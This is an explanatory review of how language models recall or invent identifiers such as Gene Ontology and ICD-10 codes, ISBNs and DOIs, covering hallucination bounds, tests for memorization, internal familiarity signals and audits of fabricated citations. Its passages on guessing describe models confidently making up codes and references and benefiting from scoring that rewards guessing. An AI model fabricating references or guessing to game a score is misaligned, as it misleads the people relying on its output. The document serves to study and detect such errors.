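Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, compared nine properties of terms and codes as predictors of these failures in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The best predictors were how often curators had used a term to describe a disease or protein, and how often its code appears in PubMed Central. The length of the term and its place in the hierarchy mattered little.

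Curators had never used about 40% of the HPO terms or 54% of the Gene Ontology terms for parts of the cell. Hier and colleagues call these unused terms "ontology deserts", and the models got only 0.3% to 0.4% of their codes right.

The share of never-used terms in a test has a large effect on the score. GPT-4o got 17.8% of the 4,023 cell-part codes right in this study. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) reports 35.6% for the same model on 1,839 cell-part terms. Only about 1,830 of the 4,023 terms had ever been used, so the smaller test probably left out the unused ones.

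HPO codes that begin with 000 were right more often than others, even after the analysis allowed for the other eight properties. Hier and colleagues suggest that these codes split into more predictable tokens. Age may also explain the difference, since the lowest numbers probably went to the oldest terms and the analysis did not include age. About 6,500 of the 10,000 possible codes that begin with 000 are in use, so a made-up one has about a two-in-three chance of matching a real code.

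Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-4o gave the right Gene Ontology code for a term 35.6% of the time, but the right term for a code only 18.4% of the time. For the HPO, the figures were 8.8% and 0.2%. Pericharla and colleagues point out that names usually come before codes in biomedical text, so models mostly learn to predict the code from the name. The models in Saadi and Wang's protein test, which scored zero when given an accession number, might therefore have done better if asked to supply the number.

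### Does the answer change when the question does?

A tester who doesn't have the list can ask again under different conditions. Bombieri and colleagues did this for 1,000 terms from each of the two lists, with 20 terms per popularity band. They scored each term by

1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1)

where M is the number of times they asked and U is the number of different codes they received. If 11 questions produce three different codes, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

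Asking ten times at temperature zero was no use, because the models usually repeated the same code whether it was right or wrong. Raising the temperature in steps from 0 to 1 worked much better. Across popularity bands, GPT-3.5's average score then had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.95 on the Gene Ontology and 0.87 on ICD-10. Asking in five languages gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.77. The researchers left GPT-4 out of this test because of cost, but report a similar trend in early trials.

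These correlations again compare band averages, so they don't show how far to trust a stable answer about a single code. A model may also favor the wrong code so strongly that it gives the same answer when the temperature or language changes.

### Teaching a model more codes

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can add codes to a model's weights. Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 pairs of each kind, with five wordings per pair and 20 passes through the data. They then tested it on those pairs and on others left out of the fine-tuning.

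| What the model had to give | Trained pairs newly right | Unseen pairs newly right | Unseen pairs newly wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPO code | 2.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Gene Ontology code | 77.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Gene symbol | 24.0% | 7.0% | 4.6% |

On the Gene Ontology, the model memorized most of the training pairs but got slightly worse on unseen ones. This is expected of arbitrary codes, since learning one doesn't help the model predict another. Gene symbols had the largest net gain on unseen pairs, at just 2.4 percentage points.

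In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) found that the same model could learn HPO codes when trained on 800 pairs. It gave the right code for 71.9% of them at some point during 20 passes. The result may be better because the larger set meant four times as many training steps, or because the researchers left out terms that curators never used. The 71.9% figure counts a code as learned the first time the model gets it right, so the model may have known fewer codes by the end.

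Before training, the researchers had asked the model for each code 50 times at a temperature of 1. If the right code came up at least once, they took this as a sign of latent knowledge, meaning that the weights held the code but the model did not normally produce it. The model learned 98.4% of the HPO codes that had come up in this test and 69.7% of those that had not.

Latent knowledge also explains most of the apparent generalization. When the model trained on 400 Gene Ontology pairs, its answers for 22 of 379 other terms went from wrong to right at some point, and most of these were among the 40 or so terms that had shown latent knowledge. Training probably made stored codes easier to produce. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has retained nothing. Some of the latent knowledge may be luck, though, because a model that knows the first four digits of a code and guesses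 the other three at random has about a 5% chance of producing the right code in 50 tries.

The training also introduced errors. Of 43 Gene Ontology codes that the model recalled correctly beforehand, it got 24 wrong at least once afterwards. These errors were much less likely for codes in the training set than for the others.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the full Gene Ontology test on the models of late 2026. The closest results for recent models come from tests of other medical codes, such as the SNOMED CT test in which GPT-5.2 and two Claude models often wrote the code for the wrong concept. Born and colleagues also ran programs that choose only from the official list of codes and so cannot invent one.

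*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) nearly isolates recall of ICD-10 codes in one experiment. A model could ask a simulated clinician unlimited questions. The clinician had the full descriptions of the correct codes but could not reveal the codes. The model still scored only 44 out of 100 on F1, which the researchers attribute largely to errors in turning descriptions into codes. A system that looked up the codes in an index did better.

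Their example of an error is M54.50, which the model wrote where the answer key had M54.5. The answer key may use an older edition, because M54.50 replaced M54.5 in the American version of ICD-10 in October 2021. If so, a model trained mostly on recent text would lose points for giving the current code.

Models rarely invent codes when the prompt includes a list to choose from. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 33 models chose codes for primary care with search results in the prompt, and most invented almost none.

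Frequency still appears to matter for newer models. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on nonexistent concepts and finds that the models behave much as they do on rare real ones. This supports using invented entities as a control, which assumes that a model guesses about an invented book in the same way as about a real one it doesn't know.

### Why a well-trained model must sometimes guess

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that some errors follow from training a model to predict text well. Their theorem is about arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that a model can learn these only from observation, whereas systematic facts follow from rules. A Gene Ontology code is an arbitrary fact, while an ISBN's check digit is systematic because it can be computed from the other digits.

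The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain.

Suppose the training text contains 100,000 statements of Gene Ontology codes, and 20,000 of them give a code that appears nowhere else in the text. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would give codes absent from the training text. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on unseen pairs of term and code. Nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements, because the model cannot distinguish true unseen pairs from false ones, and there are tens of thousands of false pairs for every true one.

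With probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text, the share of false statements is at least

s − c − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where s is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, c is the calibration error, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods and n is the number of training statements. In the example, s is 0.20 and c is 0. There is one true code for every 42,853 false ones, so the third term is 0.007, and the last is 0.022. At least 17% of the codes that the model writes will be wrong.

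The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that all the training facts are true, and that the documents are independent samples from a source that does not change. Errors in real text would probably make the model do worse. The proof also assumes that all unseen pairs are equally likely to be true. This isn't quite right for the Gene Ontology, because once the model has seen a term's code, every other code for that term must be false. A relaxed version of the theorem allows for this. If the training text covers half the Gene Ontology terms, the third term in the bound is four times as large and the bound drops to 15%.

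The bound also requires the unseen pairs to be, on average, equally common in the source. Without this assumption, the third term is multiplied by n and becomes 700, which makes the bound useless. *Innovation* (2026) discusses this dependence on the size of the training data. It also distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must make some errors from the stronger claim that its error rate roughly equals the share of unseen facts.

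The bound can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 87% error rate on the Gene Ontology. It applies to statements a model writes unprompted, in which common codes come up more often, while Bombieri and colleagues asked for every code once. The theorem also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data. Many websites copy the Gene Ontology, so most of its codes may well have appeared in GPT-4's training data several times. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about references to articles and suggest that a model's limited capacity may cause those errors. The gradual rise in accuracy from band to band also suggests that a code had to appear many times in the training data for GPT-4 to recall it.

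*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in experiments. Error rates depended on calibration and on the share of facts seen once, but the size of these effects varied too much between models and datasets for the formula to predict error rates.

### "I don't know" as an answer

A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to questions and to the answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has been through only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The new bound needs more data than the old one, because one of the terms subtracted from the 20% is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is 0.33 with 100,000 examples, which is more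 than the 20% itself and makes the bound useless, but it falls to 0.04 with 10 million.

They stress that errors are inevitable only for calibrated models. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a table and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated. Later stages of training can move a model in that direction, and Kalai and Vempala cite GPT-4 as a model that became less calibrated when its developers trained it to make fewer errors.

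Models still guess after that training, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing can only help. Bombieri and colleagues' test also encouraged guessing, since they asked for the code and nothing else.

The proposed remedy is to state a penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Under that rule, GPT-4 would have averaged about −7.7 points per Gene Ontology code if it had answered every question, and zero if it had always declined. To score above zero, it would have had to answer mainly for the most common codes. Sampling several answers at a higher temperature, and answering only when the codes agree, might identify those codes,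 but the evidence from GPT-3.5 covers only averages over many codes.

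## What the pattern of errors reveals about memorization

An accuracy score counts all wrong answers the same, even though an ISBN with the right publisher's prefix and a wrong ending is evidence of something different from thirteen arbitrary digits. A tester who has the true number can tell these errors apart, but how much the tester can learn depends on the kind of identifier. The column on public text in this table is a rough judgement, because researchers have counted mentions for only a few kinds.

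| Family | Chance pass rate | Other redundancy | Open registry | Identifier in public text | Main confound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card numbers | 1 in 10 | Length, issuer's prefix | None | Rare, except test numbers | Calculated check digits |
| ISBNs | 1 in 10 or 11 (both forms: 1 in 110) | Publisher's prefix | Large catalogues | Common for bestsellers, rare for most books | Several editions |
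| IBANs | 1 in 97 | Length, bank code, some national check digits | None | Rare, except specimens and donation accounts | Published specimens |
| CAS numbers | 1 in 10 | Name, structure, formula | Partial | Common for everyday chemicals | Guesses that match real substances |
| DOIs | No general check digit | Date, ISSN or ISBN in some | Yes | Common for much-cited articles | Guesses that lead to other works |
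| Legal citations | No check digit | Court, reporter, volume, year | Partial | Common for landmark cases | Format learned without the case |
| Gene Ontology, ICD-10 | No check digit | Disease category in ICD-10 | Yes | Rarer than the names | Real codes for other terms |

Anyone can look up whether a DOI or a Gene Ontology code is right, but an outsider can check little more about a private IBAN than whether it passes its checksum. Nobody can yet rank the seven families by how well models recall them, because the published tests used different models, prompts and samples.

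### Six kinds of wrong answer

| Answer | What it suggests | Rival explanation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right prefix, wrong tail | The model knows the publisher or court, not the item | The number belongs to another edition | Compare with the numbers of all editions |
| One digit off | Recall with a slip | The training text had the same error | Search for the wrong number |
| Real identifier of a similar entity | The model linked a number to the wrong entity | A guess hit a number in use | Shuffle the answers |
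| Same answer for many entities | The model falls back on a default | It copied an example from the prompt | Change the example |
| Valid but never issued | Calculation or luck | The registry is incomplete | Check a second registry, then count the invalid answers |
| Invalid and different every time | A guess | The weights retain the number weakly | Compare the true number with decoys |

Editions of a novel often share a publisher's prefix, so a correct ISBN for another edition looks the same as a correct prefix followed by wrong digits. Court decisions pose a similar problem because one lawsuit can produce several rulings with different citations.

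How strongly a near miss suggests recall depends on how many digits the model had to fill in after the prefix. Suppose a model gives the correct ISBN prefix 978-0-306 and picks the other six digits at random. It will get exactly one of them wrong about 1 time in 18,500, so an answer that is one digit off is strong evidence of recall. A very small publisher's prefix may leave only one publication digit and the check digit, and random guessing then gets exactly one digit wrong 18% of the time.

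The tester also has to count how many digits differ between the model's ISBN and the real ISBN of the book it named. A near match to some other book can happen by chance. If a fifth of valid ISBNs are in use, about two of the ten valid ISBNs one digit away from an invalid one belong to real books. ChatGPT's ISBN for the Spanish anthology nearly matches that of Henry James's *The Sacred Fount*, but this is no evidence that the model had memorized the James number.

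Tokenization can make one error look like several. If a tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit tokens, 9780306406157 becomes 978, 030, 640, 615 and 7, so one wrong token can change three digits. Hyphens move the token boundaries. If the errors also move when the tester asks for the hyphenated form, 978-0-306-40615-7, tokenization is probably involved.

The control with invented entities shows how many real identifiers of the wrong entity to expect from luck. A second test is needed to tell whether the rest are confusions between related entities. Suppose 42 answers are real ISBNs of other books, and 12 of those books are by the author in the question. The tester can randomly reassign the 42 answers to the 42 questions, keeping them within the same publisher where possible, and count the author matches again. If the reshuffled answers match the author only once or twice, the model has probably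 mixed up related books.

Estimates of recall based on pass rates can be too high if a model gives the same valid default answer for many items. Suppose a model recalls no ISBNs, gives one valid ISBN for 40% of the books and guesses the rest. If guesses pass 1 time in 10, 46% of its answers pass, and the formula gives a recall rate of 40% instead of zero. The invented-entity control corrects this if the model uses the same default for invented books, but counting the distinct answers reveals the problem sooner.

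A single valid number that nobody has issued could be a lucky guess, so testers need many of them to draw a conclusion. Random guessing produces about nine invalid ISBNs for every valid one. If a tester finds as many valid, unissued ISBNs as invalid ones, the model is probably calculating the check digit.

An answer that is invalid and changes every time supports only the weakest inference about memorization, because a model that appears to be guessing may still have some knowledge of the identifier. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found codes that a model produced only occasionally in 50 attempts and then learned easily. *Before the Word* (2026) cites a related finding by Gekhman and colleagues that a model can hold more facts internally than it expresses in its answers.

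With an open-weight model, a tester can look directly for traces of memorized ISBNs. The tester calculates the probability of a book's true ISBN by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and then does the same for 99 decoys. The decoys should be real ISBNs of equally popular books from the same publisher. If the weights retain nothing about which ISBN belongs to which book, the true number should rank first for about 1 book in 100. If it ranks first for 15 in 100, the model has retained some of the numbers, even if it never writes them.

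### Accuracy by digit position

Scoring each digit separately is another way to distinguish recall from pattern knowledge. In an invented example, two models answer 1,000 questions about books whose ISBNs all have a three-digit publisher number and a five-digit publication number. Both models always get the publisher number right. Model A recalls 30% of the ISBNs completely and guesses the remaining digits of the others. Model B recalls none, but it can estimate the first two publication digits from the year because it has learned that publishers number their books roughly in order.

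| Digit | A: right | A: right if all earlier digits are | B: right | B: right if all earlier digits are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication 1 | 37% | 37% | 90% | 90% |
| Publication 2 | 37% | 83% | 65% | 65% |
| Publication 3 | 37% | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| Publication 4 | 37% | over 99% | 10% | 10% |
| Publication 5 | 37% | over 99% | 10% | 10% |
| Check digit | 37% | over 99% | 10% | 10% |

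Both models get 37% of the publication digits right on average, but A's answers include about 300 fully correct ISBNs and B's probably include at most one. This is because once A has two or three digits right, it is almost certainly recalling the number and gets the rest right too, as the conditional columns show. B is no more likely to get a digit right after getting the previous one right.

Real results would be messier. Only about six of B's answers would have the first four publication digits right, so its last conditional figures would be mostly noise. If a model drops a digit, every later digit shifts by one place, so the tester has to align the answer with the correct number before scoring it. Each digit a model writes also depends on the digits before it, so an early mistake can spoil a number the model would otherwise have recalled. The tester can check for this by supplying the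 correct first digits and asking for the rest, as long as they give the same help with the decoys or invented books.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give a formal version of the distinction between A and B. A model that counts from 1 to 1,000 may reproduce a string from its training data, but it could have done so without seeing that string. They therefore compare a model trained on a string with one trained on everything else. Their score is

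(L_out − L_in) / L_out

where L_in is the loss on the string for the model that trained on it and L_out is the lowest loss that the other model reaches. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the string. The string counts as memorized once L_in falls below L_out.

Suppose a model that wasn't trained on a book's ISBN can predict the prefix but has to guess six digits. Its loss is 6 × ln 10, or 13.8. If a second model, which was trained on the ISBN, gives it a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and the score is 0.95. If the second model has learned only the prefix, it scores zero, because the first model can also predict the prefix. Ghosh and colleagues argue that measures without such a comparison greatly exaggerate memorization.

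Retraining a model for each string takes a lot of compute, so researchers use unseen strings of similar frequency instead. Invented books serve much the same purpose in a test of ISBNs.

### Asking the model about the work

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues tried their direct and indirect questions about references on six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Each model first produced 1,000 titles on 200 computer science topics. A title counted as real if a web search for its exact words returned any results. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. By this standard, 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were made up, as were 76.7% of those from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

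For the direct test, the model was asked whether the work existed, ten times for each wording. For the indirect test, it was asked in three separate sessions who wrote the work, and it then estimated how much the lists of authors overlapped. Consistent lists suggested that the work was real.

For GPT-4, a random real title scored above a random invented one with probability 0.878 using the indirect question and 0.887 using the best direct question. The indirect question did better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Combining direct and indirect questions worked best for every model.

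The method failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, all three times it was asked, named as its authors Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model can therefore guess consistently, which is also a risk for Naser's filter that keeps only titles on which models agree. The opposite error, treating a real title as invented, occurs when a model has retained the title but not its authors.

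These models are long out of date, but newer work still finds that a model's self-reported knowledge is informative. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) asked models to rate their familiarity with names and usernames from 0 to 3. The ratings predicted how accurately the models identified those people as the writers of a text. One model's ratings also predicted another's accuracy, so the ratings probably reflect how widely known a person is as well as what one model has retained. More reasoning helped most with accounts only slightly familiar to the models, so a recall test with reasoning switched off may miss some weakly retained identifiers.

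A model's claim to remember a work is weak evidence that it knows the contents. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 the references of 180 published studies and one claim from each. They asked whether it knew each paper and what the main statistical result was, and told it not to guess. It said it knew 14 of the papers. None of its answers came within 0.20 of the true effect size, measured in Cohen's d, a standard scale on which 0.2 is usually considered a small effect.

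The prompt allowed "unknown" for the result, so the model may have given no number for some of the 14. The test also included no invented papers, so it didn't measure how often the model claims to know a paper that doesn't exist.

A similar gap appears with stock tickers, the short codes for companies' shares. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (2026) tested a Qwen model on questions about 19 companies, which it answered without looking anything up. The model scored 72% on questions that linked names to tickers or asked for the industry, but 42% on questions about past annual revenue. Because the 72% includes the industry questions, it doesn't measure ticker recall alone.

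### Signals inside the model

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) also examined models' internal activity before they answered. They asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity into many separate features, to look for those that differed between known and unknown entities.

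Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four types of entity. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-parameter model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

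Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, one group of features makes the model respond that it has too little information to answer. Features for familiar entities suppress this default, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". According to Anthropic, the mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. In one case, Haiku attributed a famous paper to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who did not write it, but declined to name any paper by a less famous researcher.

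None of these experiments tested identifiers, but the same kind of misfire would explain many wrong ones. A model that recognises a famous novel may answer a request for its ISBN even if it hasn't retained the number. If so, models should guess especially often for well-known entities whose identifiers rarely appear in print, such as the disease signs whose codes GPT-4 often got wrong.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended this work to twelve models from four families, using 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. The invented names had about as many tokens as the real ones, so a classifier could not use length to tell them apart. A simple classifier was applied to the model's activity at the last token of the question. It could separate real from invented entities in every family, but its score rose clearly with an entity's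 popularity only in the two families with extra training on Polish text.

A familiarity signal doesn't determine whether a model answers. By changing the strength of this signal in Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka could raise refusals for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, or cut refusals for unknown entities from 73% to zero. Qwen3-14B also had a signal that separated real from invented names, yet it answered questions about obscure Polish entities confidently and usually wrongly.

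In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and refusing. They compared each model's preference for the most likely first token of an answer with its preference for the most likely first token of a refusal. This measure distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components in earlier layers favoured answering, and those in later layers counteracted this too weakly. A small classifier that used these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often.

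These signals measure familiarity, so an obscure real entity can look much like an invented one. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found this in the Polish Bielik models, even though the same signal separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. A tester therefore can't use these signals to decide whether a book exists.

Invented book titles are safest when they differ from real ones by more than a letter or two. Otherwise the model may recall the real book's ISBN, which would make its guesses look more successful than they are. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that three models reliably connected misspelt names of public figures with the people intended. In Gemma 2, however, "Michael Joordan" activated the feature for unknown entities.

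### A correct identifier is not a copy of the text

Verbatim memorization means that a model's weights retain a passage closely enough to reproduce it word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving a model 50 tokens of a book and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% for each token, which is very unlikely unless the model has memorized the passage.

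Researchers tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles. It had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and the researchers could extract an almost perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel by prompting the model with the book's first few words.

A correct ISBN is evidence that a model has memorized the number, but not necessarily the book's text, because it could have learned the title and number from a shop's web page that contains none of that text. A model could also memorize a whole novel and fail to recall its ISBN, for example if the training copy left out the copyright page.

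A tester also can't infer from a wrong identifier that the work was absent from the training data. Holtdirk and colleagues similarly note that even if a model can't recall an effect size from one of their 180 studies, training on the paper may still help it interpret the claim or write suitable code for the analysis.

Estimating exposure from public text doesn't solve this problem. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* compared how well Claude Fable 5.2 recalled individual peer reviewers with how often their names appeared near those of machine-learning conferences in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The correlation was only 0.31, the strongest of the measures tried. Recall correlated less with the number of papers a reviewer had written (0.13) and with citations (0.11).

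An author who wants to know whether a model has memorized her novel should test the model on passages from the novel, because neither a correct nor an incorrect ISBN shows whether the model has memorized the text.

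## Using identifier checks to oversee model output

An editor who receives a manuscript with 60 references needs to know which ones to check by hand before she publishes it, not what a model has memorized. A check digit can help her choose, but a lookup finds more errors where a free registry exists.

### Five checks in order of cost

A program should first extract the identifiers from the final version of the text. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked all the citations. He told 林 (2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that the chatbot had still added an invented reference, which he missed through several rounds of revision and the journal's editor queried.

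The program then tests the format and the check digit, which needs no network connection. After that, it looks up each identifier in a registry and compares the registered title, authors and year with those in the reference. The check that takes the most work is having a person read the source and decide whether it supports the claim.

A reference can look right and still fail a lookup. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), shows an AI-generated reference to the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The volume fits the year, the page numbers are plausible and the DOI begins like the journal's other DOIs, but the DOI does not resolve.

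A failed lookup doesn't prove that a work is invented, because the DOI may contain a typo. When *Nature*'s reporters checked suspicious references by hand, they tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, and then the cited journal's archive. They called a reference invalid only if all three failed.

### An example with 10,000 ISBNs

Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 references with thirteen-digit ISBNs, and a model invented 500 of them without calculating check digits. Validating the check digits would catch about 450 of the invented ones and miss about 50.

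Some genuine ISBNs will also fail the check. If 1% of the 9,500 contain a mistyped digit, that adds 95 false alarms. Suppose also that the catalogue lacks 2% of the genuine books, and that a fifth of the 50 invented ISBNs that pass the check happen to match some other book.

| Check | References tested | Flagged | Invented, among those flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check digit | 10,000 | 545 | 450 (83%) |
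| Catalogue lookup | 9,455 | 228 | 40 (18%) |
| Title and author | 9,227 | 10, plus false alarms | 10 |

Without the check digit, the publisher would look up all 10,000 numbers in the catalogue and flag 773 of them, including those of the same 490 invented books. The check digit therefore saves only 545 lookups and catches no invented book that the lookup would miss. It does help the publisher decide what to examine first, because a reference that fails the check is far more likely to be invented than one whose number passes but isn't in the catalogue.

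This advantage shrinks as inventions become rarer. If a model had invented only 50 of the 10,000 references, about 45 would fail the check, along with roughly 100 mistyped genuine ones, so only 31% of the failures would be inventions. Current models may be closer to this lower rate. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated Walters and Wilder's 2023 test, in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references. They found that recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent any, though some models still invent references.

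### When a check digit adds something to a lookup

Check digits matter most when the public can't search the full registry. For example, nobody outside a bank can look up a private IBAN, and the free list of CAS numbers covers only a small part of the CAS registry.

A check digit can be tested locally, which helps when a hospital or law firm may not want to send identifiers from a confidential document to an outside lookup service. Privacy tools that use checksums to recognise card numbers have the same reason to work locally. Check digits are also useful on a computer with no network connection and no stored copy of the registry.

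A program that checks an answer while the model is still writing it has to be fast. It can hold back an invalid ISBN before the user sees it, but it shouldn't simply have the model try again. If each guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being valid and the program allows six attempts, a guess will pass 47% of the time. With unlimited attempts, one eventually will. Removing the number or looking up the book is better.

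Finally, check digits can show whether the share of guesses is changing over time. Let f be the share of ISBNs that fail, b the share of genuine ones that fail because of typos, and s the share that are guesses. Then

f = b(1 − s) + 0.9s

which gives

s = (f − b) / (0.9 − b)

In the example, f is 0.0545 and b is 0.01, so s is 0.0445/0.89, or 5%, which is correct. The publisher could measure b on manuscripts from before 2023, when few authors used language models. The formula accounts for typos without anyone having to find them, but it doesn't identify which references are invented.

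With 10,000 ISBNs a week, a rise in failures from 1% to 1.5% would be about three times the standard error of the difference between two weeks, and would mean that guesses had risen from almost none to about 0.6% of the numbers. A company that monitors a model directly should keep its prompts the same, as Liu and colleagues did when they compared eight ChatGPT models on legal citations, because a change in the instructions could look like a change in the model. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems write 36 academic-style documents and found more invalid or inconsistent references when citation requirements were stricter.

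### Subtracting the errors that were there before

The largest audit of published references uses the same idea, but with titles instead of check digits. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a May 2026 preprint by researchers at Cornell, Berkeley and elsewhere, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, which included preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and published articles from PubMed Central.

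A program searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were websites or other non-academic sources, or had titles that the program had extracted badly. After a language model removed the non-academic sources and cleaned up the titles, 1.54% remained unmatched. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for those.

Some real references had no match, both before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of references without a match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, so the researchers treated the earlier share as ordinary error and counted only the excess as invented.

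| Collection | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |

These differences are small and the method is noisy, but the PubMed Central sample is very large, at about 270,000 references a month. If 1% of them normally went unmatched, the monthly rate would have a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points, or somewhat more because errors cluster within papers. An excess of 0.27 points would be easy to detect, even though most unmatched references would be real.

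The method assumes that the ordinary error rate stays the same. If authors began to cite more obscure sources, or databases took longer to add new papers, the unmatched rate would rise even if no one used language models. These changes probably don't explain most of the increase, because papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. Nearly two thirds of the monthly total in August came from PubMed Central, where they checked only a 10% sample. They consider the total a lower bound because the program accepts any reference with a real title, even if the other details are wrong.

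Most affected papers contained only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. An editor who checks only the manuscripts that look suspicious will therefore miss many of these references.

### The Lancet audit and its 91%

Topaz and colleagues published another large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They began with 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, and kept the 97.1 million references that had a PMID, the number PubMed assigns to an article. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces a long extract from the audit.

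For each reference, a program retrieved the record for its PMID and compared it with the details in the paper. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened the mismatches for harmless causes such as a shortened title. The program then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of them.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

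The 91% "accuracy" reported in 林's interview with Topaz is the system's precision. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, and the result suggests that about 3,700 of the 4,046 references it flagged were fabricated. This design could not show how many fabricated references the system missed.

High precision was hard to achieve because the program flagged only about 1 reference in 24,000 as fabricated. If it had wrongly flagged 1 real reference in 10,000, it would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of references it reported. Topaz describes false alarms as the project's hardest technical problem.

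The audit probably missed most of the invented references. It found them in 0.22% of papers from 2025, but *Nature*'s analysis with the company Grounded AI suggests a much higher rate. Grounded AI's tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references were, and reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They found at least one invalid reference in 65 of these, or 1.6% of the whole sample. They did not check several hundred other publications that the tool had flagged as risky. The sample covered all fields and included books and conference papers, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

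The Lancet audit excluded the 23% of references without a PMID, which may explain much of the gap. An invented article has no PMID of its own, so it could enter the audit only if the reference carried another article's number or a made-up one.

Both large audits used title searches to decide whether a reference was invented, and neither tested check digits. They are evidence that automated checks can measure a rare error at scale, but they do not show how well an ISBN or CAS check would work.

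### How much do journals catch?

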